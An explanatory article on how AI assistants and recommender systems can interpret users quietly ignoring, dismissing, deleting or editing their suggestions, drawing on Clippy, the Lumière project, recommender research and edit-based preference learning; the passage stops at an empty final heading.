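# How AI systems should respond when users quietly reject their suggestions

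## Quiet rejection and the systems that meet it

Quiet rejection is turning down a suggestion by ignoring, dismissing, deleting or editing it without saying why. People often do this with a computer's suggestions. For example, a writing assistant in an email program adds a suggested closing to a message, "Please do not hesitate to contact me should you require further information". The user deletes it, types "Thanks, speak soon" and sends the email. The assistant adds the same closing to the next four emails, and the user deletes it each time without giving a reason.

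The five deletions have several possible explanations, and what the assistant should do when the user starts a sixth email depends on which is true. If the user dislikes that phrase, the assistant should drop it. If they dislike formal closings in general, it should write less formally. If all five emails went to friends, the line might still suit the sixth, which is to a solicitor, and the assistant should save it for strangers. If the user just prefers to write their own endings, the assistant should stop offering them.

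A suggestion here is anything a system puts forward that the user may take or leave, such as a completion, a recommendation, a draft, an offer or a piece of advice. Explicit feedback is what users tell the system on purpose, through a rating or an instruction such as "stop adding closings". Implicit feedback is evidence about a user's wishes drawn from their behaviour. It is attractive because it takes no extra effort from the user, but somebody has to interpret it.

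### What a log records

The data come from a log, the time-stamped list of events that a program records as people use it. The four forms of quiet rejection leave different traces in the log.

When a user ignores a suggestion, the log records that the program displayed it (an impression) and what the user did next, usually more typing. The record is the same whether the user read the suggestion and decided against it or never looked at it. If the user dismisses the suggestion, such as by pressing Escape or closing a prompt, the log records that as a separate event, and the user probably noticed the suggestion. However, the dismissal doesn't show whether they objected to the content or only wanted a clear screen.

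When a user deletes a suggestion that is already in the document, the log records the insertion, the removal and the time between them. A line deleted after one second was probably removed for a different reason than one deleted an hour later in a general rewrite. Editing leaves the most information, because the program can compare its own text with the user's. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Changing "Kind regards" to "Warm regards" takes four single-letter substitutions.

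Even a log this simple can be hard to get. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes a prototype help system for Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet. The researchers needed a special version of Excel that reported which menus people visited, which dialog boxes they opened and closed, and which objects they selected. They also had to write a small language for combining these events into patterns such as "menu surfing", or a pause of a given length after scrolling. Their clues included using the undo command and closing a dialog box soon after opening it, both of which they took as signs that the user did not want an action's result. No clue was conclusive on its own, since a user might pause because they were stuck or because the phone rang. The researchers therefore combined the clues in a Bayesian network, a model that revises its probabilities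 as evidence arrives.

Silence is the weakest clue to what a user thinks of a suggestion. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave 16 people a text editor for a week and let them set up AI "partners", each with a role (finding evidence for a claim, for example) and conditions for stepping in. The writers could ignore a suggestion, use it as inspiration or have the partner apply it to the document. They often ignored suggestions to keep their flow, so ignoring one did not necessarily mean they thought it was bad. A writer who takes a suggestion as inspiration and makes the point in their own words has also used it, but a program that counts only inserted text will record it as a failure.

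### Two opposite errors

A system that misreads quiet rejection can repeat a suggestion the user does not want, or withdraw a useful one because it mistook silence for refusal.

Repeating a suggestion takes the user's time and attention, and it can provoke reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. It can also make the user's behavior a misleading guide to what they need. Before building their prototype, Horvitz and colleagues had software experts in a separate room watch people work in Excel and type advice that appeared on a screen beside the users. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system. Even when it didn't fit what they were trying to do, they often read it carefully and started trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed the users' goals correctly, and gave more of the same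 advice.

Wrongly withdrawing a suggestion is harder to detect than wrongly repeating it, because it usually leaves no evidence. If the email assistant drops its formal closing after five messages to friends, a later email to a solicitor goes out without one, and the log doesn't record that anything went wrong. If the assistant had instead added the closing to a sixth message to a friend, the user would have had to delete it again, but the log would have recorded the deletion.

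With the same evidence, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Designers usually look for a compromise, such as a display threshold (a probability of acceptance above which showing a suggestion should do more good than harm). The Excel prototype used an early version, in which a small window offered advice when the estimated probability that the user needed help passed a level the user had set. If the user did not touch it, the window showed a brief apology and closed, and the system did not offer that help again until its estimate of the most likely topics changed. The window also had a slider, which Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes as running from "bother me less" to "bother me more", so an irritated user could ask for fewer interruptions.

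### The Office Assistant

In January 1997, Microsoft released Office 97 with the Office Assistant, a descendant of this work that became the standard example of unwanted help. The Assistant was an animated character, by default a paper clip officially named Clippit but usually called Clippy. It was best known for offering to help when a user started writing a letter.

Unlike the prototype, according to Horvitz and colleagues, the shipped product kept no lasting profile of the user, did not reason about the user's skill, and considered only a few recent actions. It also left out the part that decided when to volunteer help, and the probabilistic model ran only when a user asked for assistance. Horvitz writes that the Office team added a relatively simple set of rules to bring the character forward with unprompted tips, and that the researchers worried when they heard of the plan that it would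 distract people.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Office manager, concedes in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, part of his memoir Hardcore Software, that the letter offer was "the mistake". It appeared whenever someone opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. Clicking "Yes" opened a complicated series of option screens that mostly went unused. But Sinofsky rejects the idea that more of the researchers' technology would have saved the feature. He writes that Office had too many commands for the artificial intelligence of the day to guess well, and that early test users had often praised the character. As he describes it, the letter trigger was a fixed rule of the kind Horvitz complained about. Microsoft never shipped the fuller design, so there is no way to know whether it would have fared better with millions of users.

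Clippy kept offering to help with letters no matter how many times a user had rejected the offer, according to Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher whose work on how people treat computers had influenced the Office team. Nass describes this in *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, an extract from a 2010 book. The missing user profile is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it, because the program could have stored refusals in some other way.

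Repetition was probably not the whole trouble either. Swartz, in *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, a thesis on reactions to the Assistant, found that the label on such a character, its appearance and its manners could all change how people responded. Nass reports a cheerful demonstration of the same point. The redesigned Clippy asked "Was that helpful?" and, when the user clicked "no", got angry on the user's behalf and opened a complaint email to Microsoft. All 25 people who tried it loved it, although the help itself was no better. (Microsoft did not take up the idea.)

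In 2001, Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in Office XP, saying the software was now so easy to use that nobody needed the paper clip any more (Microsoft, 2001). People have contined to joke about Clippy online long since. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) suggests that they use it to mock newer assistants because it was the original assistant people could address in ordinary language, and it failed to help.

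### A recent test in a puzzle game

One of those successors is PEARL, an AI helper for *Parallel*, a puzzle game that teaches people to write programs whose parts run at the same time. Players place signals on a board and link them. *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which PEARL responded to every new link by looking up expert notes and other players' boards and writing the player a message. It avoided duplicate messages within a session but had no waiting period between messages. The unprompted messages were on by default, but players could turn them off in a sidebar.

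Ten people with computer science degrees each played one level with PEARL and another with an older tool, which showed other players' solutions as pictures that the player had to interpret. At least five of the ten minimised or abandoned PEARL during play. Average frustration on a standard workload questionnaire was 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with the older tool.

In interviews afterwards, four of the ten players objected to the unsolicited help. One found it jarring to receive advice while still putting a piece on the track. Another said PEARL gave the answer before the question. A third, who liked PEARL overall, complained that it gave feedback on every change, even half-finished ones. These players rarely minded the content of the messages, and several valued the same kind of explanation when they had gone looking for it.

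That finding may not apply to everyone who gave up on PEARL. One player lost trust after reading a message about a piece that was no longer on the board, another thought the replies followed a script, and a third found the advice too vague to act on. The sample was also very small and technically trained, and the two tools differed in much more than timing, so it is unclear how much of the extra frustration came from the interruptions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

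The interviews captured players' reasons for rejecting help, which a log would have missed. A log would show that a player minimised a panel, but not whether the player wanted PEARL to wait until the move was finished, wanted better advice, or disliked being helped at all. Each of these calls for a different fix. Li and colleagues recommend that such helpers stay available but quiet until the player asks. That would have suited the four who objected, but it might not suit everyone. One participant put off using either tool until pressed for time, and a helper that only waits offers such a person nothing until then.

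### Assistants that make the first move

For most of their history, chatbots could not interrupt anyone because they produced text only in reply to a message. Proactive agents are AI systems that can offer help or act without being asked first. OpenAI took a step in this direction in September 2025 with ChatGPT Pulse, a feature that researches topics on its own and delivers updates based on a person's chats and connected apps. "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation", OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since described AI running constantly in the background as the phase after chat models and agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*.

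Products of this kind are now reaching ordinary subscribers. Meta's Muse manages a person's tasks in the background around the clock (Grush, 2026, *4 major reasons you won't catch me using Meta's Muse*). OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can monitor ongoing work, suggest the next step or complete it, and carry context between ChatGPT and the workplace apps Slack and Teams (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). On 2 December 2026, OpenAI added Dots, previously limited to its $100-a-month plan, to its $20 plan and also extended them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. With access to the right accounts, Dots can send emails and make purchases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

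This makes it more important to handle refusals well, for two reasons. First, the number of suggestions no longer depends on how often the user asks for something, so a system that handles refusals badly has many more chances to do so. Second, the system may already have done what the user would have refused. A user can delete an unwanted closing line in a second, but can't take back an email the recipient has read. Dots do ask for approval before sensitive actions, so the user can still decline those. Horvitz (1999) had already proposed that an automated assistant should remember recent interactions and keep learning a user's goals by observation.

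### How these systems learn

Most current assistants are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of an email, it produces a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. A company might fine-tune a general model on emails that people actually sent, so that it writes closings like the ones in those emails. Reinforcement learning trains a model without anyone having to supply the right answer. The model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This score is called the reward.

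An assistant can also adapt without training. The email program could store a note that this user has deleted the formal closing five times, and include the note in the text it gives the model before the sixth email. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged and affects only that user.

Suppose instead that the developer trains the model on deletions, with a reward of 1 when the user keeps a closing and 0 when the user removes it. The developer must still choose a reward for a closing that appeared in a side panel and was neither accepted nor dismissed. Choosing 0 gives the model the same reward whether the writer was busy or annoyed, while leaving the case out of training discards whatever information the lack of response contained.

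## What an ignored or dismissed suggestion tells the system

A writer might ignore an email closing suggested in a side panel for at least four reasons. They may never have looked at the panel, they may have seen the suggestion halfway through a difficult sentence, or they may have typed their own closing before it appeared. They may also not want the assistant to write closings, which is the only one of the four that justifies no longer suggesting them.

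Much of the research on telling these cases apart comes from recommender systems, programs that choose which films, news stories or products to show each person. People take no action on most of what a recommender displays, so its designers have a lot of inaction to interpret. In *Interpreting User Inaction in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Willemsen and colleagues (2018) surveyed users of a working film recommender to learn what it meant when they did nothing about a film it displayed. Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Impression-Aware Recommender Systems*, summarise the result as showing that inaction is not strictly negative and that its meaning depends on the context and the time. Zhao and colleagues also argue that modelling why people do nothing can help a recommender predict what they will do and choose when to recommend something.

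### Noticing and accepting

A common way to handle the ambiguity is to split acceptance into two steps. Users have to notice a suggestion before they can take it, so the chance of acceptance is the chance that they notice it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have noticed it:

P(accept) = P(notice) × P(accept, given notice)

The examination model separates problems with where or when a suggestion appears from problems with the suggestion itself. If users rarely look at the side panel, a low acceptance rate is weak evidence against the closings suggested there.

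An ordinary log shows only the product of the two numbers. If users accept 18% of closings, they might notice 30% and accept 60% of those, which would mean the closings are good but the panel is in the wrong place. Or they might notice 90% and accept 20% of those, so moving the panel would achieve little. To tell which is true, the designer needs separate evidence of what users noticed.

### A worked example

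Suppose the email assistant has no evidence about whether a user wants suggested closings, so it starts with a probability of 0.5. A user who wants them accepts 60% of the closings they notice (the other 40% come at a bad moment or too late). A user who doesn't want them still accepts 5%, perhaps when in a hurry.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, compares how likely the evidence would be in each case. If the user notices 30% of closings, the chance that they ignore any one of them is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82 if they want closings, and 1 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.985 if they don't. These numbers are close, so one ignored closing lowers the estimated probability that the user wants closings only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.985), or about 0.45. For five ignored closings, each number is raised to the fifth power.

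| What happened | Chance of this if the user wants closings | Chance of this if not | New probability that the user wants them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ignored, 30% noticed | 0.82 | 0.985 | 0.45 |
| Five ignored, 30% noticed | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| One ignored, 90% noticed | 0.46 | 0.955 | 0.33 |
| Five ignored, 90% noticed | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| One dismissed, certainly noticed | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

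After a user ignores five suggested closings, the probability is 0.29 or 0.03, depending entirely on how often the user looks at the panel. One dismissal is about as strong evidence as five ignored closings in a panel the user seldom notices.

The figure for the dismissal also depends on the assumption that people who turn down a suggested closing are equally likely to dismiss it rather than ignore it, whether or not they want closings in general. If people who don't want closings are twice as likely to dismiss one, a single dismissal lowers the probability that the user wants them to about 0.17. But someone who presses Escape out of habit may not have read the suggestion, so their dismissal should count for less.

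The calculation for five closings also assumes independence, meaning that the user's response to each closing depends on whether they want closings and not on what happened the other times. This assumption fails when the user ignored all five for the same reason. Suppose 30% of users keep the panel in view and notice every closing, while the other 70% have covered it with another window and notice none. The average rate of noticing is still 30%, but five ignored closings now lower the probability only to 0.43.

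The gap widens as more closings are ignored. After 50, the calculation that assumes independence gives a probability of about one in 10,000 that the user wants them. The version with the covered panel gives 0.49, close to its starting value, because by then the most likely explanation is that the user can't see the panel. A program that only counts silences would be nearly certain that the user doesn't want the closings, with almost no evidence for it.

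The example also treats wanting closings as a fixed fact about the user, although it may depend on who the email is to.

### Finding out what people noticed

Eye tracking is one way to measure what people notice. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recorded where students looked on Google's results pages while answering ten questions. In the first phase, which produced usable recordings from 29 students, the students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. They looked less at results further down, especially those they had to scroll to see.

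In a second phase, with usable recordings from 16 students, the researchers secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. Separate judges had rated which results looked most relevant. Among students who got Google's normal order, when the first result was better than the second, 19 of the 20 clicks on just one of the two went to the first. When the second was better, only 2 of 7 went to the second. Seven is a small number, but students also favored the top position after the researchers had swapped the two results, so they evidently trusted Google's ranking.

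This is a problem for the simplest version of the examination model, in which position affects only whether people notice something. Here, position also affected whether they accepted what they noticed. An assistant that labels one closing "recommended" may get more acceptances for the same reason, even if that closing is no better.

Joachims and colleagues therefore compared results on the same page, rather than taking a click as proof that a result was good or the lack of one as proof that it was bad. Suppose someone clicks the first, third and fifth results out of seven. People mostly read from the top down, so this person probably saw the second result and passed over it before clicking the third. The researchers would infer that the person preferred the third to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth. They would conclude nothing about the sixth and seventh, which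 the person may not have reached.

In the first phase, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% agreement between two judges. The method is approximate because people sometimes miss results above the one they click. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74%.

The researchers also tried inferring that people had rejected the result just below the one they clicked. This rule looked even better in the first phase, with an accuracy of 84.1%. But Google's order was already good, so someone who blindly clicked the top result every time would have scored 62.4%. When the researchers reversed the order of the results, its accuracy fell to 70.0%, compared with 83.0% for the rule that uses only skipped results above a click. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the result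 below their click only about half the time, which may explain the lower accuracy.

The method works only when users can choose between suggestions. An assistant that offers one closing at a time can't learn from such comparisons unless it sometimes offers several at once.

Placing suggestions at random can help show whether users saw them, even in a product with millions of users, where eye tracking isn't practical. Ma, Liu and Shen (2016), in *User Fatigue in Online News Recommendation*, studied a strip of 15 headlines on the home page of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For 1% of the traffic, Bing filled the strip with random headlines, so that those in ninth place were on average as interesting as those in eighth. Clicks still dropped sharply between the eighth place and the ninth, because people could normally see only the first eight without scrolling.

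Under the examination model, the size of that drop is an estimate of how much less often people notice the ninth headline. The experiment gives some users a worse page. A company can avoid this by reusing old A/B tests, in which different groups of users got different versions of a product, if competing ranking methods happened to put the same item in different places. An easier option for a writing assistant is to record whether its panel was open and uncovered when each suggestion appeared. This rules out some of the cases in which nobody could have read the suggestion, though it doesn't prove that anybody did.

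### Preference and confidence

Some systems don't even have a record of what they displayed. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) built a television recommender from four weeks of viewing records, covering about 300,000 set-top boxes and about 17,000 shows. The records showed what each household had watched, but not which shows it had considered and turned down.

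A recommender trained only on shows that people watched would have had no examples of anything they disliked. Treating every other show as disliked would have confused dislike with never having heard of the show. The researchers therefore separated preference from confidence. Preference is a guess at whether the viewer likes the show, and confidence is how heavily the recommender should rely on that guess.

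In their formula, the preference p is 1 if the household watched any of the show and 0 if it watched none. The confidence c is

c = 1 + αr

where r is the number of times the household watched the show (0.7 means 70% of one showing) and α is a constant. They found that an α of 40 worked well. A show that the household never watched then has a confidence of 1, one that it watched once has 41, and one that it watched twice has 81.

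Training gives every household and every show a list of numbers. To predict a preference, the recommender multiplies each number in the household's list by the matching number in the show's list and adds up the results. Training adjusts the lists to bring these predictions close to p, and it multiplies each squared error by c. A wrong prediction about a show that the household watched once therefore costs 41 times as much as an equally wrong prediction about one it never watched. (An extra penalty on large numbers stops the lists from fitting the quirks of the training data too closely.)

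A single missing action has little effect, but many together can matter. The average household watched about 107 shows and left more than a hundred times as many unwatched, and those unwatched shows together still influenced its recommendations.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea by predicting what people would watch the following week, leaving out anything they had watched in the previous four. They measured how far down the recommended list those shows appeared, where 0% is the top and a random order would average 50%. Ranking shows by popularity gave 16.46%. Among versions that used lists of 100 numbers, one that treated the amount of viewing as a direct measure of preference scored 13.40%. Using yes-or-no preferences lowered this to 10.49%, and adding confidence lowered it further to 8.56%. The tests used a logarithmic version of the formula because some video recorders had logged hundreds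 of viewings of one program.

Hu and colleagues could check whether the shows people watched ranked near the top of the recommender's list, but they had no reliable record of which shows people disliked. Their test therefore provides little evidence about whether the recommender was right about dislikes.

Apparent acceptance can also mislead. A television left on all evening may play shows nobody is watching, so "Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" halves the weight of the third show in a row on the same channel and cuts that of the fifth by 99%. An assistant could similarly give less weight to a suggested closing that a user accepts and deletes a second later.

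The formula's main weakness for interpreting quiet rejection is that it gives every unwatched show the same confidence of 1. Hu and colleagues point out that a more careful version would distinguish between a show on an obscure channel, one that aired at the same time as a favorite, and one that didn't interest the viewer. An email assistant can already do some of this because it has a record of what it displayed. It can give more weight to a closing that the user dismissed than to one it never offered.

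### Counting impressions

Many newer recommenders record impressions, the items shown to a user, so their designers have to decide how to count an item that got no response. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 papers describing such systems. Of the recommenders, 29 treated these items as negative evidence, 13 treated them as neutral, and one, a job recommender, treated them as positive. The majority gives weaker support for the negative reading than it seems to, because 28 of the recommenders assumed a meaning and only 11 learned one from the data.

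Counting an ignored item in its favor sometimes improves recommendations, though it seems perverse. Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and Cremonesi (2022), in *Replication of Recommender Systems with Impressions*, tested several existing methods on three public datasets. On two of them, from a news service and the online marketplace FINN.no, most methods that improved on the ordinary recommender treated impressions as positive. On the third, from a television and film service, treating impressions as either positive or negative didn't help much.

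Results varied even within one dataset. When the researchers added displayed items to users' histories, a news recommender that looked for users with similar histories improved from 0.008 to 0.067 on a measure of ranking accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The same change lowered the score of a recommender that looked for similar articles from 0.009 to almost zero.

Ignored items can be a good bet, probably because an earlier recommender usually chose them for seeming to suit the user. They start out more promising than the average item, and being ignored may not cancel that advantage. In the worked example, five ignored closings lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.29. If the average item in a catalog had a probability of 0.01, the ignored one would still be a much better choice. Whether to show it again is a separate question, because the user has already had five chances to take it.

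One compromise is to lower an item's score gradually as impressions accumulate. Lee and colleagues developed such a method, impression discounting, for LinkedIn in 2014. As Pérez Maurera and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies an existing recommender's score by a discount based on how many times the item has been on the user's screen, how many days have passed since the last time, and where on the screen it appeared. For example, a job with a score of 0.8 and a discount of 0.6 drops to 0.48, just below a job the user hasn't been shown that scores 0.5. Including the position partly accounts for how likely the user was to notice the item.

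In 2017, another group proposed a cruder rule that sorts items first by how many times they have appeared, in steps of three. An item that has appeared three times drops below every item that has appeared twice or less, whatever their scores.

Both methods had mixed results in the 2022 replication. The results for discounting matched LinkedIn's findings on the marketplace data but not on the other two datasets. This was only a loose check, because LinkedIn's researchers had measured errors in predicting people's responses, while the replication measured the quality of the top of the list. The rule with steps of three made television and film recommendations less accurate but more varied, as its inventors had also found.

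### Repetition in the news

Ma and colleagues' Bing study helps explain why a simple count of impressions is a poor guide. They analyzed four weeks of records from a million users. When a user returned within two hours, an average of 11 of the 15 headlines had already appeared on their screen.

Overall, the more often a headline had appeared, the less likely people were to click it. The decline was steepest among people who clicked on news most. But when a headline appeared several times within three or ten minutes, clicks rose at first and then fell. Most people visit Bing to search for something, so Ma and colleagues suggest that they may not notice a headline until it has appeared a few times. If so, people didn't click the first few times because they hadn't noticed the headline yet.

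When a headline was in first place on its second appearance, frequent and moderate clickers were more likely to click it if it had previously been in fifteenth place than if it had been in first place both times. This fits the examination model, because they had probably missed the headline when it was in fifteenth place.

People who seldom clicked did the reverse, and were more likely to click a headline that had been in first place both times. Ma and colleagues think that repetition reinforced the message for these readers. Headlines that stayed in first place may instead have been bigger stories, since Bing ranked headlines mainly by how many people clicked them. Headlines still on the page a day later also had high click rates, probably because only major news stayed there that long.

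Ignoring a headline was much weaker evidence about interest in its subject than about interest in the headline itself. Clicks fell as people were shown more headlines from the same category, such as sports or politics, but far more gradually than when the same headline was repeated. By analogy, a user who ignores one suggested closing several times may be tired of that closing but still open to others.

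Ma and colleagues then trained a ranking system on this kind of history, including how often a headline had appeared, where, and how long ago. They tested it on clicks from the final week, with a score that rises the nearer the clicked headline is to the top. It scored 12% higher than a system that used click rates and facts about the user and the headline, but no history of repetition. The gain was 25% for frequent clickers and 4% for people who seldom clicked. Because the test reordered headlines from old records, it couldn't show how people would have responded if Bing had used the new order.

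### Skipping a short video

On short-video apps such as TikTok and its Chinese rival Kuaishou, a video typically fills the screen and plays automatically, so someone who swipes past it has almost certainly seen at least a moment of it. A skip is therefore closer to dismissing a suggestion than to ignoring one.

Pan, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System*, describe how Kuaishou uses skips. They define a skip as watching for less than three seconds. They also use two positive signals, watching a video for longer than 50% of its other viewers and watching for longer than 60% of them. The system takes in a user's viewing history with these labels attached, along with details such as the user's age and the video's category. It then predicts all three responses to each new video and adds them up with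 different weights, with a predicted skip counting against the video. (Other recommenders learn from rejection more directly, with a "not-to-recommend" loss that penalises a model for favoring items the user has turned down.)

Pan and colleagues ran a seven-day A/B test of the new system on a 5% sample of Kuaishou's users. People who had it used the "reduce similar videos" button 0.251% less often, and 0.049% fewer people used the button at all. Positive answers to a satisfaction questionnaire rose by 1.060%, and negative ones fell by 0.089%. These changes are very small, but on an app of that size they can affect many people.

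It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the skips, because the comparison system lacked the entire component that processed the labeled viewing history, including data on videos people had watched for a long time. To isolate the effect of skips, the researchers would have had to remove only the skip label and keep the positive ones.

Each press of the "reduce similar videos" button is explicit feedback, so fewer presses are encouraging. An audit of YouTube's controls has examined whether such feedback changes what an app recommends. A skip within three seconds is harder to interpret than a button press, even when the user certainly saw the video. They may have disliked it, watched it the day before, or put the phone down because someone came into the room.

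## What an edit tells the system

When a user dismisses a suggested closing, the assistant learns at most that the closing was wrong for that email. When the user changes "Please do not hesitate to contact me should you require further information" to "Thanks, speak soon", the assistant also gets an example of what would have been right. The edit is also better evidence that the user read the suggestion, because people seldom rewrite a line without looking at it.

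However, an edit still comes without a reason, and the reason may have nothing to do with how the user likes to write.

### Four reasons for changing a draft

Suppose the assistant drafts this message to a friend who is helping the user move house: "I'll meet you at 12 Mill Lane on Tuesday at 3pm. Please do not hesitate to contact me should you require further information." The user changes it to: "I'll meet you at 21 Mill Lane on Thursday at 3am. Thanks, speak soon."

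| Change | Reason | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new closing | Taste: the user finds the formal line stiff | Write less formally to friends |
| "12" becomes "21" | Fact: the assistant had the wrong address | Correct the stored address |
| "Tuesday" becomes "Thursday" | New circumstances: the friend has just phoned to change the day | Update the calendar |
| "3pm" becomes "3am" | The user's own mistake: a typing slip | Query it before the email goes out |

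Only the new closing reflects the user's taste in writing. The edit distance is 15 words, and the closing accounts for 12 of them. The address correction accounts for only one, although the wrong address would have sent the friend to the wrong house.

Other records can help separate these cases. If the user replaces the closing in five emails to friends, taste is the likely reason. If the user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" and moves the calendar entry at about the same time, the plan has probably changed. But a log that holds only the two versions of the text can't show whether "Thursday" is a new plan or a mistake.

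People also edit for several reasons at once. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives examples of doctors' answers to patients. One doctor kept the first paragraph of the AI's draft unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. A program that inferred a preference for longer paragraphs would be wrong, because the doctor was adding information the draft lacked. Another doctor replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word message, perhaps out of a preference for short messages or because parts of the draft were irrelevant to that patient. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which uses clinicians' edits to improve AI-written documentation, warns against treating every such edit as a correct answer for a model to copy.

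As a precaution, a system can record what a user changed without guessing why. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans a seminar series and emails the speakers. When a user edits one of its plans, the system prompts a language model to summarize the change and the stage at which it happened, with the instruction "Do not infer motives". When it later drafts an email, it prompts the model to reuse the user's earlier style edits where they suit the recipient. For example, a system could record that the user "replaced the formal closing in an email to a friend" rather than that the user "prefers informal writing", which is only one possible explanation for the edit.

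Ten people used the system on two consecutive days to schedule simulated speakers. Their average effort rating fell from 3.20 to 1.88 on a seven-point scale, and one reported making fewer edits because the system had learned their style. But the study had no comparison group using a version that didn't learn, so some of the drop may have come from practice.

### Putting a preference into words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, took the opposite approach and asked a language model to explain each edit. In their framework, PRELUDE, the user has a hidden preference that depends on the context, and the assistant tries to keep the total amount of editing as low as possible over many tasks. Their algorithm, CIPHER, handles each new task as follows:

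1. The program converts the new request into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar texts.
2. It finds the past requests with the most similar vectors (either one or five in the tests) and the preference it stored with each.
3. If it has found several preferences, it asks the language model to condense them into one short phrase.
4. It adds the phrase to the model's instructions, and the model writes a draft.
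5. The user edits the draft, and the program measures the edit distance.
6. If the distance is above a small tolerance, the program shows the model both versions, asks what they suggest about the user's preferences, and stores the answer with the vector. Otherwise, it stores the phrase that it used for this draft.

For example, after the user rewrites the closing of a message to a friend, the program might store "informal, with a brief closing". It should retrieve that phrase the next time the user writes to a friend, and a different one for a letter to a solicitor.

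Because CIPHER works without training, the developer doesn't have to fine-tune a separate model for each user, which would be expensive and could undo the results of earlier safety testing. Users can also read and correct the stored phrases, which helps if a preference goes out of date.

The last step treats an untouched draft as evidence for the phrase that produced it. Gao and colleagues did this because a model that compares two identical texts will infer that the user has no preference, even if the draft was good because it followed one of the user's preferences.

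CIPHER was tested on two tasks, summarizing articles and writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. The articles came from five kinds of source and the notes from four, and each kind had its own hidden preference. For instance, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief and use bullet points, while emails about personal problems had to be short and informal with no closing. The assistant was never told which kind of source it was working from.

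OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated the user. The researchers first asked it whether each draft fitted the hidden preference, and asked it to revise the draft only if the answer was no. Without that first question, GPT-4 rewrote every draft, including good ones.

The table shows the total edit distance over 200 rounds in tokens (words or parts of words), averaged over three runs. For methods that looked up past cases, the figures all come from versions that computed vectors the same way.

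| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits, shown to the model as they were | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, with five retrieved preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference, supplied by the researchers | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing of the summaries by about 31%. Its best result for emails, which used a different way of computing the vectors, was a 73% reduction, to 8,391 tokens. Inferring one preference for all kinds of summaries led to 20% more editing than learning nothing.

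CIPHER's largest gain came on emails, even though looking up similar past cases barely worked for that task. When it retrieved five past summaries, between 66% and 76% came from the same kind of source as the new article. For emails, the figure was only 25% to 27%, about what picking at random from four equally common kinds would give. One possible explanation for the gain is that some phrases suited most of the emails. CIPHER stores a phrase again whenever the user leaves the draft alone, so such a phrase would gradually spread through its memory.

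*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that several of the test's hidden preferences overlapped and that some, such as "clear", described what a language model does anyway, both of which would make the test easier. It also reports only a weak correlation (−0.43) between edit distance and how accurately an assistant had identified the preference, partly because two drafts written to the same preference could need very different amounts of editing. An unedited draft gave the assistant no reason to improve, whether it matched all of the preference or only 65% of it.

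Their alternative, PROSE, learns from texts the user wrote without seeing a draft. It writes its own version of each text, compares that with the user's, and revises its description of the user's style until the two versions match or it runs out of attempts. It then splits the description into parts and checks each against the user's earlier writing. If it inferred "never uses exclamation marks" from a letter of condolence, it should drop that part when it finds exclamation marks in the user's birthday messages. PROSE scored 33% better than CIPHER on their revised test, although a language model again played the user. It also needs examples of the user writing unaided, and someone who always starts from the assistant's drafts may not produce any.

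Gao and colleagues had three people edit a mixture of summaries from CIPHER and from the version that was given the true preference. The editors didn't know which was which. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, and their total edit distance was 211 tokens. For the other version, the figures were 77% and 98 tokens. But the researchers had told the editors which preference to apply, so this tested whether CIPHER's output fitted a stated preference, not whether people's own edits would have revealed one.

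### Training a model on edits

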